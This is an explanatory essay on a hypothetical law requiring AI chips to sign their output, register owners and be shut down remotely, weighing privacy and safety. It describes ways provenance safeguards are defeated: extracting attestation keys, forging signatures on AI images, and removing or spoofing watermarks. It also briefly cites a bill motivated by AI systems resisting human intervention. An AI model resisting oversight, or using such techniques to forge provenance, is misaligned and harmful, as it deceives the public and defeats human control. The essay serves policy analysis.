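# AI chips that sign their output and can be shut down remotely: risks to civil liberties and safety, and the safeguards needed

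## What a mandate to sign, register and shut down AI chips would contain

AI chips are the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The most powerful ones fill data centres, but graphics cards, laptops and phones can run smaller models at home. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways of using these chips to control what people do with AI. The strictest combination of their ideas is a full mandate, a law that would require every AI chip to attach a digital signature to what its AI produces, register every chip under its owner's name, and let an authority shut chips down remotely. No law or formal bill known in early December 2026 contains all three parts, but separate laws, bills and products come close to each of them.

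Suppose the full mandate is in force in its widest form, and a woman buys a graphics card for her home computer. The shop records her name in the chip register next to the card's identity number. She downloads a free image model, types a description, and gets a picture of her country's interior minister as a sulking infant on a throne. The model runs entirely on her card, so no AI company sees the request. Before the file reaches her disk, a protected part of the chip signs it and attaches the signature and a certificate that identifies the chip. She posts the picture under a pseudonym.

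The minister's office complains. An official with access to the register reads the chip's identity from the file, looks it up and finds her name, without asking the website who runs the account. If the authority decides that she broke a rule, it can have the card's certificate revoked, after which websites no longer trust anything the card signs. It can also withhold the next chip licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the card slows down or stops. The same steps would lead an investigator to a man who fakes a grandson's voice to get money from a grandmother, which is the kind of case supporters of such a rule would have in mind.

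### Keys, certificates and attestation

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. The signing software first reduces the file *m* to a short, fixed-length number, its hash *H(m)*. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash. The software then combines the hash with the secret key *s* to produce the signature, σ = Sign(*s*, *H(m)*). Anyone with the file, the signature and the matching public key *p* can run the check Verify(*p*, *H(m)*, σ), which succeeds only if someone with access to *s* signed that exact file. The signer can safely publish *p* because working out *s* from it would take far more computing than any attacker has.

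A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain device, program or person. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that a page really comes from a bank, for example. The body that grants certificates, called the issuer, can also revoke (withdraw) them, usually by publishing a list of those it no longer vouches for. Whoever controls the issuer therefore decides which chips count as genuine.

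All of this fails if a device's owner can copy out the secret key and use it elsewhere. Chip makers guard against this with a hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip that holds the key and signs with it. Software can request a signature but cannot read the key. The root of trust also makes possible remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its identity and the software it runs. A remote server first sends the device a fresh random number. The device hashes its software, signs the hashes together with the random number, and returns the result. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.

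Much of this equipment is already in ordinary use. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features that on-chip controls would need. On iPhones, these features block unauthorised apps from being installed. Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module, a small component that serves as a hardware root of trust, which many multiplayer games use to prevent cheating. Google uses remote attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. None of these systems signs an AI model's output or lets a government shut down chips remotely.

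### How chips became a tool of policy

CNAS was addressing a fairly narrow problem, the smuggling of AI chips past American export controls. It feared that wider controls would hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries, so it proposed moving part of the enforcement onto the chip. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module, which would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence at intervals. CNAS also proposed what it called verification, which would let a chip's user prove a claim about a computation, such as the size of a training run, without handing over sensitive data.

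CNAS said that none of this required secret monitoring of users or back doors in the hardware. It did require a way to track who owns each data-centre chip, and inspections where tampering was a concern. The 2024 design already had an off-switch and the beginnings of a register, but no output signing.

Physical security was the weak point, because commercial chips do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to them. CNAS thought leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build chips that did. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones an international treaty would most need, including enforcement built into the chip, were also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take another four years after development to become widespread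 enough to matter. If a legislature passed the full mandate today, it would require hardware that nobody yet sells in a version secure against a determined owner.

CNAS also saw an advantage in installing the features early. Governments would not have to use them at once, and a software update could later apply new export rules to chips already in use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, because changes to chips take a long time to reach the market, engineers should prepare tools now that governments may or may not decide to use. This would give regulators flexibility, but owners could not easily predict from the law on the day of purchase what their chips would allow three years later. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that careless designs could help governments extend surveillance and suppress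 legitimate activity, and they call for limits on what outsiders may learn from a chip and do with the information.

### Three parts that can stand alone

Output signing needs neither a register nor an off-switch. A chip's certificate could show only that a genuine chip made the picture, without identifying the chip's owner. Marking AI output is usually meant to expose deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) and fraud, and in stronger versions to trace them to a source. The nearest law is California's SB 942, which *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes as the state's AI content watermarking statute. Watermarking differs from signing because it places a statistical pattern in the content itself, while a signature accompanies the content.

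A register can likewise exist without the other two, and Nvidia already runs something close to a private one. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that, to stop smuggling, the company is requiring non-American "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing, to install a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets Nvidia verify each chip's identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the same reason for legislating, to keep advanced chips away from foreign adversaries, particularly the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times'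 *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article.

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to a registration mandate. Its June 2026 text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would allow the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of where each exported data-centre chip is and who uses it, but does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch. The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last senator whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

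Finally, an off-switch can work without anyone signing output or listing owners. Its supporters want a way to halt dangerous AI. The closest bill to this part of the mandate is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), though its orders would go to large AI companies and cover their models, not chips. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, justifies the bill by the risk that powerful systems go rogue or resist human intervention. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself and that the government would get no universal switch. The bill was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

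None of the other main AI bills before Congress combines signing, registration and shutdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reviewed these bills in September, including one that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development and a planned ban on superintelligence. The closest match to the full mandate is a research proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button". Ansari describes it as combining chip registries, licences that chips need in order to run, and hard caps on how much computation they may perform, but does not list output signing among its elements.

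### What the combination adds

Nobody has built or formally proposed the full mandate, so its effects have to be inferred from its parts. Some of them are fairly clear. A signature identifies the chip that made a picture, and a register identifies the chip's owner. An official needs both to connect pictures with people. With both, the official can trace a picture to a person, as in the satirist's case, or can start with a name, find the chips that person owns, and search public websites for everything those chips have signed.

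The off-switch can be used to enforce the signing and registration requirements. CNAS suggested withholding an operating licence from a user who refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. Under a full mandate, the authority could do the same to an owner who disables signing or lets a register entry go out of date. A lapsed licence stops the chip before the owner can contest the decision, unlike a fine or court order, which takes time and can be contested before it takes effect.

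Shutdown is also a broader penalty than revocation, which affects only what a card signs and lets the owner keep using the machine for everything else. If the card is shut down, a dispute about one picture could stop the satirist from playing games and editing video, or from earning a living if she works on that computer. Because the register groups chips by owner, an authority could extend the order from the card that made the picture to every chip under the same name.

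### Which chips the mandate would cover

The mandate's effect on private individuals would depend mainly on which chips it covered. A narrow mandate would cover only data-centre accelerators, the specialised chips that AI companies and cloud providers buy in bulk. A wide one would also cover home graphics cards, phones and laptops.

Most people who have worked on the subject prefer the narrow version. O'Gara and colleagues argue that rules aimed at the companies developing the most capable AI are more feasible and more desirable than rules for everyone. They say that there are only a handful of these companies, and that they typically use large numbers of advanced chips (more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, for example). They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. This comparison makes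 a narrow rule look a little narrower than it is, because "all chips" includes the cheap controllers in washing machines and toys, which could never run an AI model. Even so, the rule would leave nearly every household device alone.

Current bills in Congress take this approach. The May 2025 text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the chips it covered by their export-control class. The June 2026 text does the same but excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and exempts every chip inside the United States. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts those who operate a model, or offer it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

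There is also pressure to extend the controls to gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought these cards in large numbers and wired them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. That practice would become more attractive if only data-centre chips carried controls. CNAS also left open the possibility of "some limited mechanisms" on consumer graphics processors if the government ever put them under export control, although it would prefer chip firms to make their consumer and data-centre products more distinct.

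Signing would create the strongest pressure to extend the mandate beyond data-centre accelerators, because the three aims involve different chips. A rule limited to those accelerators would work reasonably well against smuggling, since they are the chips smugglers deal in, and against the most dangerous models, which at least for now need a great many of them. But a forger needs only one decent graphics card and a downloaded model to make deepfakes, so the rule would miss forgers who work at home, and any forger who knew about it could start working there.

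The chain of events that led to the woman losing her graphics card can happen only under the wide version. Under the narrow version, her picture is unsigned and her name is not in any register. If she uses an online image service instead, the signature identifies a chip that belongs to a cloud company, and an investigator has to ask that company, or the service that rents from it, which customer made the request. Her risk of being identified then depends on account records and the law that protects them.

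A legislature could also require signing on every device but registration and shutdown only in data centres. That would keep remote shutdown out of people's homes. But a forgery made at home would then carry the signature of a chip with no registered owner, and anyone who wanted signing in order to catch forgers would soon ask for registration to cover home devices too.

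## How a chip could sign what its AI produces, and what the signature proves

A signature on the image file alone would show only that the satirist's graphics card had signed the picture of the minister. The card could just as easily sign a scanned drawing or a holiday photo. To show that an AI model made the picture, the signature has to tie the picture to the model and to the request behind it.

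Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, describe a way of doing this, which they call input-model-output attestation. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. A small program in there hashes the input *I* (here, her typed description), the model's weights *M* (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the output *O* (the picture). The processor then signs the three hashes together:

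σ = Sign(*s*, *H(I)*, *H(M)*, *H(O)*)

The signature represents the claim that this model produced this output from this input, written *O* = *M(I)*. Replacing any of the three makes the signature invalid. The hashes don't reveal the prompt or the weights, although someone who guesses a short prompt exactly can hash the guess and confirm it.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a standard for AI that runs on people's own computers. Its certificate records the time to the millisecond, hashes of the query, the response and the model, an identifier for the device, the software version, and how heavily the user has compressed the model. The computer's Trusted Platform Module signs this record. To check a response later, an auditor traces the module's own certificate back to its manufacturer, verifies the signature, compares the machine's system software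 with an approved version, and looks up the model's hash in its publisher's list. Finally, the auditor hashes the response and checks whether the result matches the record. A model that its user had modified at home would fail the check against the publisher's list, because nobody would have published its hash.

Vinjam and Narukulla had in mind hospitals, law firms and banks, which may have to prove which model gave which advice, and whose ordinary logs others would have to take on trust. So their certificates go into a store on the user's side, where each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so that nobody can remove one undetected. A mandate meant to trace pictures around the internet would instead have to require the certificate to be attached to the file. The main industry standard for this is Content Credentials, also known as C2PA after the coalition that wrote it, which defines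 a signed record of how a media file was made and edited.

Signing an AI's output need not take long. Duddu and colleagues timed their system on an Intel server processor with very small models, the largest of which had 14.7 million parameters and guessed whether a face was under 30. The hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to attest each answer. With the smallest model, which predicted incomes from census data, this made the job take about 40 times as long. But the hardware can instead attest an ordinary signing key once, and that key can then sign each answer in under five milliseconds. Hashing the model is slower, taking 97 milliseconds for the 59-megabyte face model and one photo. At that rate a four-gigabyte image model would need six to seven seconds, so a practical system would hash it once as it loaded. Duddu and colleagues have not tested the design on the graphics processors that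 run most AI.

Nobody sells any of this yet. In *Beyond Training*, a companion to the hardware survey, Ansari (2026) checked the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service and found no per-output certificates. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own servers can recognise it when a customer's program sends it back, but this doesn't give an outsider a certificate for the finished answer. Ansari puts per-output certificates in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research. Ansari also assessed them theoretically against twelve combinations of attacker and skill, and did not rate them adequate against any.

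### What counts as an output

The deeper problem is that a chip can't identify what it is producing. A graphics processor running an image model multiplies large grids of numbers, much as it does when it simulates weather or draws water in a game. The result is another grid of numbers, which software on the main processor turns into a picture, compresses and saves. So the chip must either sign everything it computes or rely on software to indicate which results are finished texts or images.

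Duddu and colleagues rely on software, a short script inside the sealed environment, to decide what to hash. An outside body certifies the script, and anyone checking a signature consults a list of which scripts may make which claims. This works well for a company that wants to prove something about its model, but an owner who does not want signatures would run a program that never asks for one. To prevent that, the chip would have to refuse to run any AI program that isn't on an approved list, and it would have to recognise AI programs by arithmetic that many other programs also use. The simplest solution would be to refuse every unapproved program of any kind, which would extend a rule about signing output to control what software people may run on machines they own.

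A chip that had to sign everything its AI produces would have to sign frames from many video games, which now draw each frame at low resolution and use a neural network to fill in the detail. At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts less than 17 milliseconds, which is less time than a single hardware attestation took in the *Laminator* tests. The faster kind of signature could keep up, but the chip would produce 216,000 signatures an hour, nearly all for frames that the player sees once and nobody stores. A legislature would presumably exempt games, but developers could then avoid signing by labeling other programs as games.

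Phones use neural networks to remove noise from photographs and sharpen faces. If each such use counts as AI output, an ordinary birthday picture gets the same mark as an invented riot, and people will soon learn to ignore the mark. If only substantial changes count, someone has to say how much is substantial, and the camera software has to measure it. (Google's Pixel 10 phones already sign the photos they take, but it is Google's software that decides how to describe them.)

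Signing autocorrect's output fails for a different reason. Autocorrect often produces a single word, and a signed hash of "tomorrow" matches that word no matter who typed it. If a small language model corrects four words in a 300-word letter, signing only those words is useless, and signing the whole letter credits the AI with text that a person wrote.

The models behind large chatbots are often too big for one chip, so no single chip produces the whole answer it would have to sign. A server may instead split the work across eight chips. Each computes part of every step and exchanges partial results with the others, while all eight also work on other customers' requests. The main processor then turns the resulting numbers into text, so none of the eight ever holds the customer's answer in readable form. Either all eight sign fragments that are meaningless on their own, or software assembles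 the answer and has one chip sign it without verifying it.

A workable law would probably name certain kinds of finished file and put the duty on the programs that write them. Most people probably never modify their software, so even a rule that can be evaded would likely mark most of the AI pictures that people make casually. But a duty on the makers of popular AI programs would bring the same benefit without any new chips, and the people the chip was supposed to catch are the ones who would bother to change the program.

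### Signature, watermark or database

Even a perfect signature is easy to lose. It is separate from the content, usually stored in the file's metadata (details such as its date), which many websites remove when someone uploads a picture. Taking a screenshot also loses the signature. Signatures on text are even easier to lose, because people copy only the words.

A signature also doesn't fit comfortably inside a short text. A common type takes 64 bytes. Quantum computers may one day work out the secret keys behind signatures of this type, so standards bodies have approved replacements. One of them, ML-DSA-65, takes 3,309 bytes. Written as text, the 64-byte signature would take up 88 characters of a 280-character post. An ML-DSA-65 signature would need 4,412 characters, or nearly sixteen posts, not counting the certificate. If eight chips each signed a reply with ML-DSA-65, the signatures would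 total more than 26,000 bytes. One such signature would add only about 0.1 per cent to the size of a three-megabyte photo, so size matters mainly for text.

A watermark survives copying because it is in the words themselves. In one common method, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model more likely to choose words from the first half. A detector with the same key counts how many of a text's *n* words come from the favoured half. Human writing should contain about *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. A 200-word text with 140 favoured words is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 100, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. A 50-word post with the same proportion, 35 favoured words, is only 2.8 standard deviations above, which would happen by chance about once in 300 posts.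 A website that used this threshold and received a million human-written posts of that length a day would wrongly flag more than 3,000 of them.

A chip cannot add this kind of watermark afterwards, because the nudging happens while the software is choosing the words. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) cites research showing that, under certain assumptions, paraphrasing can remove any text watermark, and that changes too slight for people to see can hide an image watermark from detectors. It also cites work showing that attackers can make real pictures test positive for a watermark. Kherraz considers these false positives more worrying than removal, because people would stop believing the detector altogether.

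If a text has neither a signature nor a watermark, an investigator would need a record to search. The AI provider could store a hash of every output, and anyone could hash a suspicious text and look for a match. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so the edited text would not match. Storing a hash of each sentence would help with partial copying, but common sentences such as "Thank you for your email" would match many innocent people's letters.

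The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests identifying AI-generated text by searching for it. AI companies would let search engines index conversations from their free services, and a reader could highlight a passage to see whether it matched one. The index would show only the AI's replies, with personal details removed. The memo estimates that a service with 200 million weekly users would produce on the order of billions of conversations a year, which search engines could handle. According to the memo, a reader might still be able to identify a user by piecing together the replies. Letting users opt out would ease that problem, but the memo warns that it might greatly reduce the system's reliability.

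A cloud company already has its users' text on its servers. The satirist's card does not send her pictures to anyone, so to include them in such a database, it would have to report each new picture, or at least its hash, to someone else's server. Text made at home would have to be reported in the same way to be traceable after someone copies it, unless a watermark survives the copying.

### What a valid signature proves

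If the certificate is still attached and every check succeeds, the signature proves only that someone with access to the key signed this exact file. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that a signature made by ordinary software does not show which software was running. An operator could replace an audited model with another and keep producing well-formed, correctly signed records.

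Sokolov's remedy is to have the machine's security chip sign a report containing a hash of the output, a measurement of the model, and a fresh random number from the person checking. In a small experiment, the check accepted a good report, flagged one where the model's measurement had changed, and rejected both an old report replayed as new and a forged output attached to a genuine report. The security chip was a software imitation and the "model" was a stand-in value, so the experiment shows that the protocol is coherent but not how well real hardware would resist an attack. As Sokolov says, hardware attestation shifts trust, in this case to the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the reports.

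An outsider can't necessarily settle a dispute by running the model again. Most models choose their output partly at random, so a second run may give a different answer. Even if both runs use the same random starting number, chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding errors can change the answer. Both the accused and the accuser may therefore be unable to reproduce an output even if its signature is valid.

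The signature does not show whether the content is true, who originally wrote it, or whether someone is using it to deceive. A correct summary of a court judgment and an invented one get equally valid signatures. A poet who asks a chatbot to repeat her own poem gets back an AI-signed copy. If a satirist posts an AI-generated picture as a joke and a stranger reposts it as a leaked photograph, the signature is the same, although only the stranger is trying to deceive anyone.

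People could also exploit the problem shown by the repeated poem to discredit genuine footage. An official embarrassed by a real video could have an aide pass it through an AI model that barely changes it, then circulate the signed copy as proof that the whole video was AI-generated. That claim would be false even though the signature was valid. Viewers who had learned that a signature means "fake" would have little reason to look for the original.

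A missing signature proves even less, because older cards would go on working for years without signing anything, and so would chips from countries without the rule. Kherraz expects that some small countries would decline to require marks in order to attract AI companies, as the Bahamas did with cryptocurrency firms. Suppose that AI made 300 of 1,000 pictures, and that chips signed 240 of those 300. The 760 unsigned pictures would still include 60 made by AI, about 8 per cent. Someone who assumed that unsigned pictures were authentic would be wrong about those 60, which will include most of the deliberate forgeries because forgers have the most reason to avoid signing.

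### Signing real recordings instead

Kherraz concludes that, for pictures and sound, it would be better to sign real recordings than to mark AI output, because a forger wants to remove an AI label, while a news photographer wants to keep proof that a picture came from a camera. A small chip just behind the image sensor would sign each picture with the camera's own key at the point where the signal becomes digital. Microphones would work similarly. A Content Credentials record would track later edits, so that a viewer could compare the published picture with the original.

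Blu-ray players are a precedent. Their manufacturers need a licence, each player has its own keys, and the licensing body can cut off a player whose key has leaked. Camera makers are easier to regulate than the people who can run an AI model because there are fewer of them. Kherraz expects them to welcome a feature that an image generator can't offer. Signed times and places would also expose a deception that doesn't involve AI, passing off an old photograph of one war as a new photograph of another.

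The scheme has gaps. A camera pointed at a fake image on a screen will still sign the photograph it takes. Almost all published pictures have been edited, and the last edit could replace the entire image, so viewers are protected only if they look at the original. The scheme doesn't cover text, which no sensor captures, and Kherraz would leave that problem to watermarking research. It also disadvantages people who own older equipment. A bystander who films a police beating on a five-year-old phone has no signature to offer, and if audiences come to expect one, they may not believe her.

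Still, I think the comparison favours the camera on one important point: it does not need the forger's cooperation.

### Stolen keys and framed owners

Both schemes depend on the key staying where the manufacturer put it and the device signing only what it should. Nikon's Z6III camera shows how quickly this can fail. On August 27, 2025, Nikon (2025) released an update that added its Authenticity Service, meant to make images more credible, to the camera. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company confirmed a fault eight days later. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the fault, later obtained a valid camera signature on an AI-generated picture.

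Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. Customers who had done nothing wrong received an email saying that their pictures' credentials were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of origin. The revocation didn't fully work. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service. The software people use to check signatures could look up revoked certificates but didn't do so by default, so it still accepted the pug image. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that other checking sites also still accepted the falsified images. According to PetaPixel, Horshack believed Nikon had done everything it could.

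An issuer can revoke a signature within weeks, but much of the public may go on believing it is genuine. Revoking it can also invalidate honest people's proof along with the forger's, and under a full mandate the issuer could use the same power to shut someone out.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that were fully up to date and that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000. With a stolen key, they could forge reports that passed as genuine, and they passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI work with no protection. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also obtained keys from AMD's equivalent technology. For output signing, this means that a person with one such key could produce a valid certificate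 for a picture that no protected chip had made.

The chip companies don't consider this their responsibility. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its technology was never meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope. A fix would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for that. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the manufacturers designed these processors for guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues therefore mention defences that confirm a processor is in a secure building, or that trust only particular processors known to be in one. Neither defence helps with a graphics card in someone's home, because the owner has the physical access the attack requires.

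Besides the owner, a repair shop, a former partner or the previous owner of a second-hand card may have had physical access to it for an afternoon. If one of them extracted the satirist's key and used it to sign a sexual deepfake of a neighbour, the certificate would identify her card, the register would list her as its owner, and every check an investigator ran would succeed. If many devices shared the key, the forgery would not point to her in particular. But Kherraz notes that one theft would then discredit all of those devices. Designers who want to limit that damage will therefore prefer a separate key for each device, even though a stolen one can be used to frame its owner.

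Framing her may not require theft. A chip signs whatever approved software sends it, whether its owner, her teenage son or an intruder who controls her computer over the internet typed the request. If someone else typed it, the signature is genuine but implicates her. Courts are used to this problem with internet addresses, which identify a connection and not the person using it, but a certificate from tamper-resistant hardware would look far more conclusive. Duddu and colleagues count it among the benefits of their design that an operator cannot later deny which input an output came from, and an innocent owner would have to argue against that property.

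A complete log might help her show that someone had forged a certificate with a stolen key. In the store that Vinjam and Narukulla propose, each certificate is linked to the one before it, so a certificate forged elsewhere would not appear in her chain. A prosecutor could answer that she kept a second chain, unless the chip also counted its own signatures. To use this defence, she would also have to hand over a dated list of everything her card had ever generated, even if only as hashes.

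## How signatures can expose the people behind them, and how to prevent it

An official who wants to know who made the picture of the interior minister can look up the satirist's chip in the register. But the satirist could lose her anonymity even without a register. If her graphics card signs every picture with the same key, every picture comes with the same public key, and anyone can use it to group them. This is linkability, the ability to tell that two signed items came from the same device or person. It is weaker than identification, since someone can link two pictures without knowing who made either. But once someone connects one of the linked pictures to her name, they can connect the rest to her too.

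Suppose a woman's AI chip has signed 200 pictures that she posted online, 199 under a pseudonym and one, a poster for her choir's spring concert, under her own name. A program that collects public pictures finds the same key on all 200, so whoever runs it can attribute them all to her without a court order or help from the website. A poster she makes in her third year online also exposes jokes she posted in her first, and deleting it doesn't remove copies that other people have saved. Even if she slips only once in every 200 posts on average, the chance of at least one slip in 200 posts is about 63 per cent. If the chip had used a new key for each post, the slip would have linked her name only to the choir poster.

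A design can protect her very well from the public but not at all from the state. The public, which includes her employer and any foreign intelligence service, sees only what is in the file. The issuer that certified her key may also have a record of which device asked for the certificate, when, and from what internet address. A state that can compel the issuer can get those records, combine them with the chip register or a phone company's data, and order the issuer to keep records it doesn't keep now.

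### How a million chips become a hundred

Even without a reusable key, a certificate can reveal a chip's owner through details that seem harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that any of 1,000,000 chips could have signed a picture. The certificate shows a region that contains one chip in 50, which leaves 20,000 chips. It also shows a software version that one chip in 20 runs, which leaves 1,000, and an hour when only one owner in ten is active, which leaves 100. An investigator can check 100 people by ordinary means, and one more detail shared by only one chip in 100 would leave a single suspect on average.

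The multiplication is accurate only if the details are unrelated. If the software version is especially common in that region, it rules out fewer chips there, and more than 100 remain. An unusual combination of details can leave far fewer than 100.

Posting from one account makes it easier to narrow down which chip the satirist uses. Her posts are pseudonymous, but the account publicly links them, even without signatures. Each post reveals another hour when the chip was active and perhaps another software update, so fewer chips match the whole series than match any one post. To protect her, a designer therefore has to limit what the certificate reveals as well as change the key.

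### What researchers have found in Content Credentials

No country yet requires chips to sign AI output, so the best evidence comes from Content Credentials, the signed histories that some cameras, editing programs and AI services already attach to media files. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, published a long review of them in September 2025. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* draws on the specifications, developers' public discussions and interviews with people who had worked closely with the standard. It found that a credential can include latitude, longitude and altitude, the time, the make and model of the camera, and a list of edits. The label shown to viewers usually contains much less, but the companies that handle the file can read everything except what has been redacted.

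Websites that strip this information give people some accidental privacy. C2PA's designers want to make credentials "durable" so that they survive the stripping. A program keeps a second copy of the credential in an outside database and marks the picture with a watermark that points to the copy, so anyone who can read the watermark can recover what the website removed. The World Privacy Forum found few such databases so far. C2PA warns that details a user has redacted may remain accessible, because a lookup can find an earlier version. Lawmakers who want signatures to survive a screenshot would probably require something similar. The satirist might then take a screenshot to remove her certificate and wrongly believe it was gone.

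C2PA has tried to keep people's names out of the core standard. In January 2024 it removed the fields for "identified humans", a change its drafters called philosophical. A month later a separate group began writing an optional identity extension, which can draw on sources such as driving licences and social media accounts. According to C2PA, an identity statement may refer to a person, a pseudonym, nobody, or a piece of hardware with its own identity. Whoever writes the rules therefore makes that choice, and a government could make names compulsory without changing the standard.

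In its own harm assessment, C2PA (2024) rated the loss of options to stay anonymous or use a pseudonym as high in both severity and likelihood. It rated the tracking of political dissidents through databases of credentials, or demands that those databases release sensitive information, as high in severity but only low to moderate in likelihood. The ratings are the judgements of a task force that consulted outside groups, not measurements, and they describe the period of initial adoption, when a few companies use the standard by choice. A mandate would make the lower likelihood rating out of date, because the databases would then cover people who had never agreed to take part.

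The most detailed account of how the tracing could happen is *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026 by WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video. It works through seven fictional scenarios and attributes harm to three causes: misuse by lawmakers and regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and faulty implementation. About thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust, together* (2026).

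Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) reprints parts of several scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that her distributors require and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the program attaches her account details to everything she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name. She has not used AI, and the setting that would have protected her was in an advanced menu she had never opened.

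In another scenario, similar to the example of the million chips, an organisation documenting war crimes removes every name from its footage, but the footage still shows which editing tool produced it. In safer countries, the organisation signs its videos with its own name, and those videos show the same tool. So few groups use that tool in the conflict zone that a hostile state can use public files alone to work out who filmed there. In other scenarios, an anti-disinformation law helps a government find the reporter who exposed it, and a local newsroom's credentials reveal that it secretly worked on a foreign outlet's investigation. Mondaq's *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* mentions a person who loses the chance of a job for having verified content that the government disliked.

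WITNESS thinks credentials are increasingly necessary. In the near term, it worries less about a dictator than about a well-meaning regulator who requires them without understanding what they reveal. Its report sets out red lines and forms of oversight to put in place before harm occurs. In *Privacy-First Transparency*, its January 2026 advice on the European Union's code for marking AI content, WITNESS asked that markings contain no personally identifying information by default, that any user data be limited to what is strictly necessary, and that control of that data not be centralized. The advice matters beyond that code. According to WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), the EU's transparency duties for AI content became enforceable in August 2026, and company representatives dominate the committees that decide what compliance means.

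The agreement between these assessments is weaker evidence than it seems, because WITNESS led the harm assessment for C2PA and chairs the coalition's task force on misuse, and the World Privacy Forum relies partly on that assessment. The scenarios show how tracing could work, but not how often anyone has done it. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a conference talk about newsrooms, also reported substantial weaknesses and noted that field journalists may be in physical danger if someone learns their identity or location.

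All of this evidence is about a system that people can, at least in principle, decline to use. C2PA asks toolmakers to let creators opt in, and much of its protection for people at risk depends on that choice, which people don't have if their chips must sign everything.

### Records of the people who check

Checking a signature can also expose the reader. If a man wants to know whether the picture of the minister is real, his software may contact the issuer's server to check that the certificate is still valid, or fetch the full credential from a database. The server can then record his internet address, approximate location, the time, and what he looked up. WITNESS points out that C2PA's specifications include no way for him to refuse this and do not require anyone to tell him. C2PA rated reader tracking as moderate in severity but high in likelihood. Searching a database of output hashes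 would create the same kind of record.

Giving each of the satirist's pictures its own certificate protects her but can make this worse, because a query about a certificate then shows exactly which picture someone is looking at. If she used one key for everything, the query would show only that someone was looking at one of her pictures.

There are two fairly simple ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked without telling the issuer what someone is reading. The reader's software can download the whole list of revoked certificates and search it locally, or the signer can attach a recent statement from the issuer that the certificate is valid. But the list has to be short enough to download often, and an attached statement is out of date as soon as the issuer revokes the certificate. The default setting that led checking tools to accept Nikon's revoked certificates also kept people's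 reading habits private.

### Printer tracking dots

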